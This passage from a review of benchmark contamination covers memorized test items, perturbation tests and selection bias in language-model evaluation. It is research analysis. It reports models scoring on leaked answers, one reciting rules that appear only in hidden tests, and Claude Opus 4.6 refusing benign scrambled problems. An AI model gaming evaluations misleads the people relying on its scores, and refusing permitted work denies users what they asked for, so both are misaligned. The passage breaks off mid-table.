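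The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched as well. Three checks followed:

- Annotators looked for the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and found it 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance.
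- People with 15 minutes solved 4.36 GSM1k problems on average and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K's release in 2021, each scored about the same on the two tests.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop further (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorization explains only part of the gap.

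Leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. In 2024, some models' GSM8K scores were too high, which made comparisons with models without inflated scores unfair, but the leading models had made real progress.

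A replica of a benchmark measures score inflation directly, without anyone having to find the leaked text. It doesn't show which items leaked, and it may miss some of the inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded items also helps with unseen items of the same benchmark, so such training could also raise scores on a faithful imitation of GSM8K. Replicas are also expensive to build. GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K, began with 2,108 problems. Once researchers send the questions to a company's model, they have to trust the company not to train on them.

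### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

In 2025, contamination became central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, in which a verifier normally rewards correct answers, but they replaced the verifier with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
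|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, on a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Assigning rewards by coin flip gave the model no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from wrong-answer or coin-flip rewards, or got worse.

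*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a useful habit that training brought out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. After training, even with useless rewards, it wrote code in roughly 90% of answers or more. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

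Why would a coin flip strengthen anything? The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives answer *i* an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r stands for the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens (words or parts of words) in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. With random rewards, the expected advantage is zero, so the pushes should cancel out.

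But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which typically keeps a token's probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value in each round. Once the probability passes a limit, only updates that move it back toward the old value take effect. In Wu and colleagues' examples, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it gets corrections from both sides. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction remains and on average the token becomes more likely. Random rewards would therefore reinforce outputs the model was already very likely to produce.

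Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen relied on memorized answers on MATH-500. Their evidence includes the truncated questions and a retest on new problems. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions, held back 300 for validation, and repeated the experiment with ten-step expressions.

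Because the answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, the reward had to give partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, it was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 50, an answer of 49 earns 0.49. With this reward, the model improved steadily, and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and a reversed reward made performance collapse.

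This does not rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues say it does. RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also consists of long sums with no words to interpret, and a habit such as writing code may help less there. Shao, Li and colleagues tested two years of the same competition, which allows a fairer comparison. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is too recent to be in the training data, the useless rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The difference amounts to only a few problems, because each year has 30, but it fits the memorization account.

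The gain was overstated partly because the starting score was too low, and this part of it reflected neither memory nor reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's score fell sharply when they wrapped each question in the standard chat format, which the base model had not learned to use. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to what it could already do without that format.

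### Inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which, like other language models, processes text through a stack of layers. They compared the model before and after training with useless rewards, and concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers, while later layers adapt to the signal.

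To test this, they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. On MATH-500 problems that they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, the clean set, accuracy on the selected problems stayed at 70%. In another experiment, they weakened selected neurons in layer 19 only when a detector flagged a question as probably memorized. The detector flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems and none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

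Yan and colleagues define a leaked problem too broadly, as any problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. That can include problems on which training fixed the format or led the model to write code. The original model also scored 78% on the leaked problems in the restoration experiment, so it could already solve many of them. Weakening the neurons removed only 19 of the model's 128 correct answers. The results are good evidence that some of the gain depends on something specific to MATH-500, but they don't show that all of it was recall.

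Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The model often improved when they switched clipping off. Shao, Li and colleagues had found no improvement without clipping in their main runs, though they reported that the outcome varied greatly with the random seed.

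According to Chen and colleagues, clipping reduces entropy, meaning the model concentrates on fewer different answers. This helps if most of its answers are already right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated without improving much.

They also propose that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and n of them are correct. With random rewards, the correct answers lose an expected n(G − n)/G of the credit they should have received. For 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But this is all the credit they should have received, so on average they receive none in either case. The formula can explain why training disturbs a strong model less, but not why the model improves.

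Chen and colleagues' best evidence that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. When trained with random rewards and without clipping, this model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training broke down. However, they also say that both the original Llama model and R1 show contamination on MATH-500. A weaker Qwen model that may also be contaminated gained less, so contamination is at least not sufficient for a gain of that size.

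Researchers still disagree about what caused the 21-point gain, but none of the proposed explanations is that the rewards taught the model new mathematical skills. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao, Li and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This matters for other research because many papers had used Qwen alone to show that a new training method worked. When the team tried two such methods on other model families, the methods often produced no gain.

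### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. Each task gives a model a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests check the model's changes. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

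Its first reason was faulty tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of those tasks had serious flaws. Some tests checked for details that were not in the bug report. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%.

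The second reason was contamination, which is connected to the first because a model can pass a test with an unstated requirement if its training data described the real fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equal to 6 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software being fixed, and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

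OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference repair and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Other models judged how much the answers revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models reproduced task-specific text:

- GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact repair for a Django login function after seeing part of the description.
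- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and quoted a code comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task description and its repair from little more than the task's number.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the solutions. OpenAI gave no rates, so the examples don't show how often this happened. A questioner with the answer and 15 turns will also find more such cases than ordinary use would.

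*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models identified the file to be repaired up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. More than half of the apparent recall may be good guessing. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded the cases that its method flagged as contaminated, the ten best published results fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. The drop was above 20% for bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, and below 10% for quicker ones.

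A 9-point loss is serious when the leading models are only a few points apart, but it can't account for most of the rise from 40% to above 80% in a year, even if contamination didn't help the earlier models at all. The evidence best supports OpenAI's narrower point that small improvements near the top of this benchmark no longer mean much.

OpenAI responded by moving to SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about those tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete repair. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged ones from the main scores of Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas*, itself a newer coding benchmark, has experts rewrite the task descriptions. It compared models' successful repairs with the originals and found far less similarity than verbatim recall would produce,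 but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination.

### Models that recite the test

By November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had reported more explicit signs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When working on the tasks normally, it stated such rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

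The paper's main experiment concerns four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Switch off the usual stopping signals, so that the model keeps writing after its answer.
3. Compare every further question it writes with the rest of the test set, ignoring anything that was in the prompt.
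4. Count an item as leaked only if the whole question, all its options or context, and the reference answer match, apart from capital letters and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and then wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble". When the model was given one question from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were complete matches. Reproducing further test items is stronger evidence of leakage than completing a truncated question, because the prompt contains no part of the leaked items.

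The rule can flag clean data and miss leaked data. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one can write the other without having trained on it. All four models matched 12% to 15% of that test, and the paper does not count this as evidence of a leak. Zero matches also do not prove that the training data was clean, since a model may have learned from an item without reproducing it.

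The paper measures how far scores depend on leaked items with an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average falls only from 77.95 to 76.48, and about a third of that loss comes from the WinoGrande matches.

Zero credit removes the benefit of memory, but it also removes credit for items that the model could have solved without it. On GSM8K, ERNIE falls from 91.21 to 17.21. Since 80.1% of the items leaked, no model with that leak could score above 19.9, however good it was at arithmetic. If ℓ is the share of leaked items and u the accuracy on the others, then

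Anti-Hack score = (1 − ℓ)u.

Dividing ERNIE's scores by 1 − ℓ, the share of items that did not leak, gives its accuracy on those items. Its accuracy on the leaked items can be calculated from the points it lost.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100% | 100% |
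| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 34.6% | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

If ERNIE would have solved the leaked items as often as the other items, contamination added about 5 points on GSM8K, rather than 74, and about 9 on GPQA. The same calculation over all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average score of about 84, still higher than the original average of any of the other three models.

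That estimate is probably too high for ERNIE, because the strict rule misses items that the model had seen. On HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with the reference solution, so it had already seen nearly all the items that the rule counted as clean. ERNIE's real average is probably between 68.55 and 84. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is unclear whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four, and a newly written test like GSM1k would be a better way to find out.

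## Tests that change the wording or the numbers

In a perturbation test, researchers alter the items of an existing benchmark and run the models again. This takes less work than writing a new test of equal difficulty, such as GSM1k. If the altered items require the same reasoning, a model with the skill being tested should score about as well as before, while one that relied on a remembered answer or a familiar phrase should do worse.

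### One problem in four forms

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) give a simple example from GSM8K in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. The first two rows below paraphrase it. The other two are invented to show two more changes that researchers make.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? | 72 |
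| New numbers | Natalia sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many does she sell altogether? | 36 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original, plus the remark that five of the May clips were slightly smaller than the rest | 72 |
| Different method | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and May together, and half as many in May as in April. How many does she sell in April? | 32 |

Each change exposes a different shortcut. A model that has memorized "72" fails on the new numbers but still passes with the irrelevant clause. A model that uses every number in its calculation subtracts the five small clips and answers 67. A model that has learned to divide the first number and add the result gets the first three versions right but answers 72 to the last. So passing a perturbation test doesn't rule out a shortcut that still works after that particular change.

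A drop is also ambiguous, as the earlier formula A = s + (1 − s)c shows. Suppose a model solves 70% of the items by skill and its shortcuts work on half of the rest, so it scores 85%. If the change disables every shortcut, the score falls to 70%, and the 15-point drop equals the inflation. If half of the shortcuts still work, the score falls only to 77.5%, and the drop is half the inflation. But a model that solves 85% of the items by skill alone also drops 15 points if the new items are harder and it solves only 70% of them. Strange formatting and refusals can also lower the score on the changed version. To treat a drop as inflation, researchers need evidence that the two versions are equally hard.

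### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Apple. The team replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables, generated 50 versions of each problem, and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. In a further test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

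| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

22 of the 25 models scored lower on average on questions with new names and numbers than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

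Some of these drops could be due to chance. The original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model that solves 80% of such questions will score between about 72% and 88% on most tests of that length. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) compared each model's change in score with the variation expected by chance. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better.

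Two of those four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. Mirzadeh and colleagues list identical averages and spreads on the new versions for the base and instruction-tuned forms of Llama3-8b, although the two forms scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The same is true of Gemma-7b, which had the largest drop.

However, 100 questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. Ivanova and colleagues tested one model from each of seven families together and found weak evidence of a general decline.

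The new problems may also be harder because their numbers are larger. In the template Mirzadeh and colleagues use as an illustration, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals range from 100 to 500. Using a separate addition test, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's sums right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the originals. That 4.5-point difference could explain most of the model's 5.9-point drop if the other templates were similar. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

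Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large drops on their harder problems. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. One wrong step is enough to make an answer wrong, so over four independent steps this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, while the model's accuracy fell by 7.9.

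They also object to treating each answer as a weighted coin flip. They think a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever names it contains, and Gemma2-9b did not meet that standard. This inconsistency is a weakness, but it doesn't necessarily inflate a score, because chance can help a model on some of the original problems and hurt it on others.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical model treats the versions of one problem as related and separates the effect of larger numbers:

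log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the problem + β₁ · variant + β₂ · γ.

Here *variant* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. A problem containing 48 and 12 has γ = 1.68 + 1.08 = 2.76, and multiplying both numbers by ten raises γ to 4.76.

Without the γ term, the scores of eight of the 20 models changed significantly. Adding it removed the effect in four of them, and the new versions did contain larger numbers overall. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. GPT-4o, among the strongest models in the original study, lost 0.1 points. The evidence for inflated scores is therefore reasonable for a few small models of that period and weak for most others.

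### Clauses that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drops were significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

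Whether a clause is irrelevant can be a matter of judgment. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 clauses, the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points.

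One clause that passed the review mentioned a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order. A rejected clause gave the weight of some bags the season before as 8 kilograms each, which could leave a reader unsure which weight to use. GPT-4o was the version available when Apple ran its study, so progress between models can't explain why GPT-4o's drop almost disappeared.

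The filter may make the models look better than they are, because a clause that misleads one language model is likely to look ambiguous to another. The two models that reviewed the clauses often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of them and the other 36%. The drops were close to zero with either selection, which makes it doubtful that the 2024 result mainly measured a failure to reason, although only Apple's own clauses could settle the question.

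### Small changes that require a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem. The simple variant needs the same method as the original, while the hard variant looks similar but can't be solved that way. Both have a new answer, so a model can't succeed by reciting the old one.

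| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Most of the 18 models scored only a few points lower on the simple variants. MetaMath-13B was the clear exception. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 7% of their simple variants. On problems from MATH's test set, which serve as a control, its score rose slightly, from 5% on the originals to 8% on the variants. Since the changes had not made the problems harder in general, memorization almost certainly caused the drop on the training problems.

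All 18 models did worse on the hard variants, but the annotators had deliberately made these more difficult. The study's best-known figures, drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, compare the hard variants with the simple ones. The drops from the original problems to the hard variants are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models to separate errors due to memorization from those due to difficulty. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as applying the original method without checking that it still worked. One original problem seats ten people at a round table and asks for the probability that three people chosen at random are sitting together, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and each speaker must sit next to the previous one. The second speaker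 can be any of the ten people, and that person's two neighbors can speak first and third in either order, so 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify and the answer is 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. The model could solve the problem but sometimes applied a familiar method that didn't fit. If the sample of o1-mini's errors is typical, such mistakes lowered o1-mini's score on the hard variants by about 8 points, though this estimate is rough because the sample has only 20 errors.

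o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o grew on the new problems, so these results don't suggest that progress between models was overstated. The lead was 27 points on the original problems, 33 on the simple variants and 39 on the hard ones. Part of the increase may be a ceiling effect, since o1-mini had little room to improve on the originals. Even so, if the newer model's advantage had come mainly from memorized answers, the new problems should have reduced it.

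### Tests of 2026 models

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways while keeping the numbers and answers the same. Some changes were mild, such as replacing words with their opposites and supplying a key. Others reversed the letters of every word, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. When the text needed decoding, the prompt explained the change.

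Across the 13 changes, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the altered text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled letters as an attack. The five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, had average losses of up to 54%. Their accuracy held up fairly well with the word substitutions and was worst on the scrambled text.

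Models must decode the scrambled problems before they can do any mathematics. On the same AIME 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Asking the models only to restore the text would show how much of each drop came from decoding.

The test also counts an answer as wrong if it reaches the length limit of about 32,000 tokens. On one layout, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems. The drops show that some models handle unusual formats badly, but not that their scores on normally printed AIME problems were too high.

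Barker and colleagues made a milder change, giving GSM8K problems new small numbers. Their program has a language model write each solution as a formula, such as *April + April/2*, and checks that the formula produces the known answer. It then chooses new values, recalculates the answer and edits the text. They reported that GSM8K scores fell by 12.2 points for GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters), 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) and 25.8 for Gemma4 (31 billion).

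These figures overstate the effect, because Barker and colleagues used only problems that GPT-OSS had solved and then measured every model's drop from 100%. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems and GPT-OSS 1,885, so Gemma4 must have solved between 80% and 86% of the problems that GPT-OSS got right. It scored 74.2% on the new versions. If the 732 problems that passed the researchers' checks are typical of those that GPT-OSS solved, Gemma4's real drop was between 6 and 12 points. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1's was between 1 and 7.

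GPT-OSS's 12-point drop is also overstated, because a model that solved a problem once may fail it on a second attempt. Its original accuracy was 94.3%, so such failures could account for up to 6 of the 12 points. Some of the rest may come from faulty problems, since the checks on them were mostly automatic.

The results on MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, show how misleading the baseline can be. DeepSeek-R1's reported drop is 3.4 points, but it scored higher on the new versions (96.6%) than on the full original set (88.4%).

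Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made increasingly severe changes to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and new formatting well. All four fell below 80% of their original accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as being told to ignore part of the task. They also tended to calculate an answer when a problem rested on an impossible premise. Both are real failings, but a model can have them and still have solved the original problem properly.

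### Predicting which correct answers will break

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants predict whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the organizers change it. One track covers four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a second covers gpt-oss-120b. The organizers apply seven kinds of change to problems that a model always solves. They call an answer robust if no change lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if any change lowers it by at least 25.

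Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that estimating a problem's difficulty helps predict whether a model's answer will be robust. They trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate from a model's internal activations how long a reference model would reason about a problem. They then predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. For the small models, this method was right in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 when using only the problem's length and 18 when giving every answer from the same model the same label.

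On the competition's hidden cases for the small models, the probe got 10 of 14 right, only one more than the constant labels did. For problems from MATH, the relationship reversed, and answers to harder problems were more likely to survive. The method is not yet a general way to find fragile answers.

The label "spurious" is also too strong. Six of the seven changes preserve the answer, but the seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists. This change decided the label more often than any other, though in a sample of only seven olympiad problems. When Ishraq and colleagues gave 164 contradictory problems to Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, none of its 274 answers pointed out the contradiction, and 44% gave the original solution. Some of those solutions may be memorized, but a model that works through a familiar problem without checking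 its premises would also produce them.

Training on altered problems can raise a model's score on one kind of change without making it more robust to others. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems generated from templates with one extra condition, such as a further price change in a question about the cost of a phone call. The model improved slightly on different problems with one extra condition but got worse on problems with two. Since the GSM-Symbolic templates are public, a developer could train on them in the same way, and a retest with new numbers in those templates might not reveal it.

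## Tuning to a benchmark, selective reporting and chance

A benchmark score can be too high even when no answers have leaked and the model has used no shortcuts. Before publishing a score, a developer chooses a prompt, a harness and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in its training). If the developer tries several of each and keeps whichever score best on the benchmark, the final score is inflated, because those choices came out ahead partly by chance.

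### How much luck is worth

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems in one year of AIME, the mathematics competition. The standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between one result and the long-run average, is

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. For the difference between two such models, it is √2 times as large, about 13 points. A model that scores 60% may be no better than one that scores 47%.

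If a developer tests ten variants that each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and reports only the best score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average. This is because the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

| Questions | Runs | Standard error of a score (points) | Standard error of a difference | Average gain from reporting the best of ten |
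|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In this table, ten runs help as much as ten times as many questions, but only because the model has the same chance on every question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which depends on the questions the test happens to include. With K runs, the standard error is

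√((data variance + prediction variance/K)/N).

If a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.09. One run on 30 questions then has a standard error of 9.1 points. Ten runs reduce it to 7.5, but more runs cannot bring it below 7.3. Rerunning the test also cannot remove all of the bias from picking the best of several variants. If ten variants always repeat their answers, but each knows a different half of the material, the best score still overstates that variant's accuracy by about 14 points, however many times the test is run.

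Comparing two models question by question removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. In Wang's example, two models score around 50% on HumanEval, which has 164 programming exercises. A simple comparison of their scores needs a gap of 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers and averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Miller (2024) had already recommended such averaging in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang measured how much it helps.

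Agents' scores also vary from run to run, even on longer tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run through the whole benchmark they used. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

### Choosing prompts and settings

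The bias from selection is often much smaller than 14 points, because many tests are longer and the variants' results are not independent. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for 11 open models, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The best prompt's score on those questions was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

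Only part of this gap is luck. The reference is a weighted average over the shortlist, in which a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the best prompt's real advantage also counts as bias. It is better to choose the prompt on half the questions and score it on the other half. Averaged over ten random splits, this gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best-prompt score, so luck probably added a little under a point.

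The settings used to test a model can change its score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing only the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. A developer who tunes the settings for a new model but not for its rival can therefore report a gain even if the new model is no better. The paper recommends tuning the settings for each model separately, keeping them fixed across benchmarks, and averaging scores over at least ten runs on small tests.

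### Claimed training gains on retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning. Several of these started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. Tu, Wu and colleagues retested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). In the table below, the ten-run averages come from Hochlehnert and colleagues and the 32-run averages from Tu, Wu and colleagues.

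| Model | AIME 2024, as reported | AIME 2024, ten runs | AIME 2024, 32 runs | AIME 2025, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
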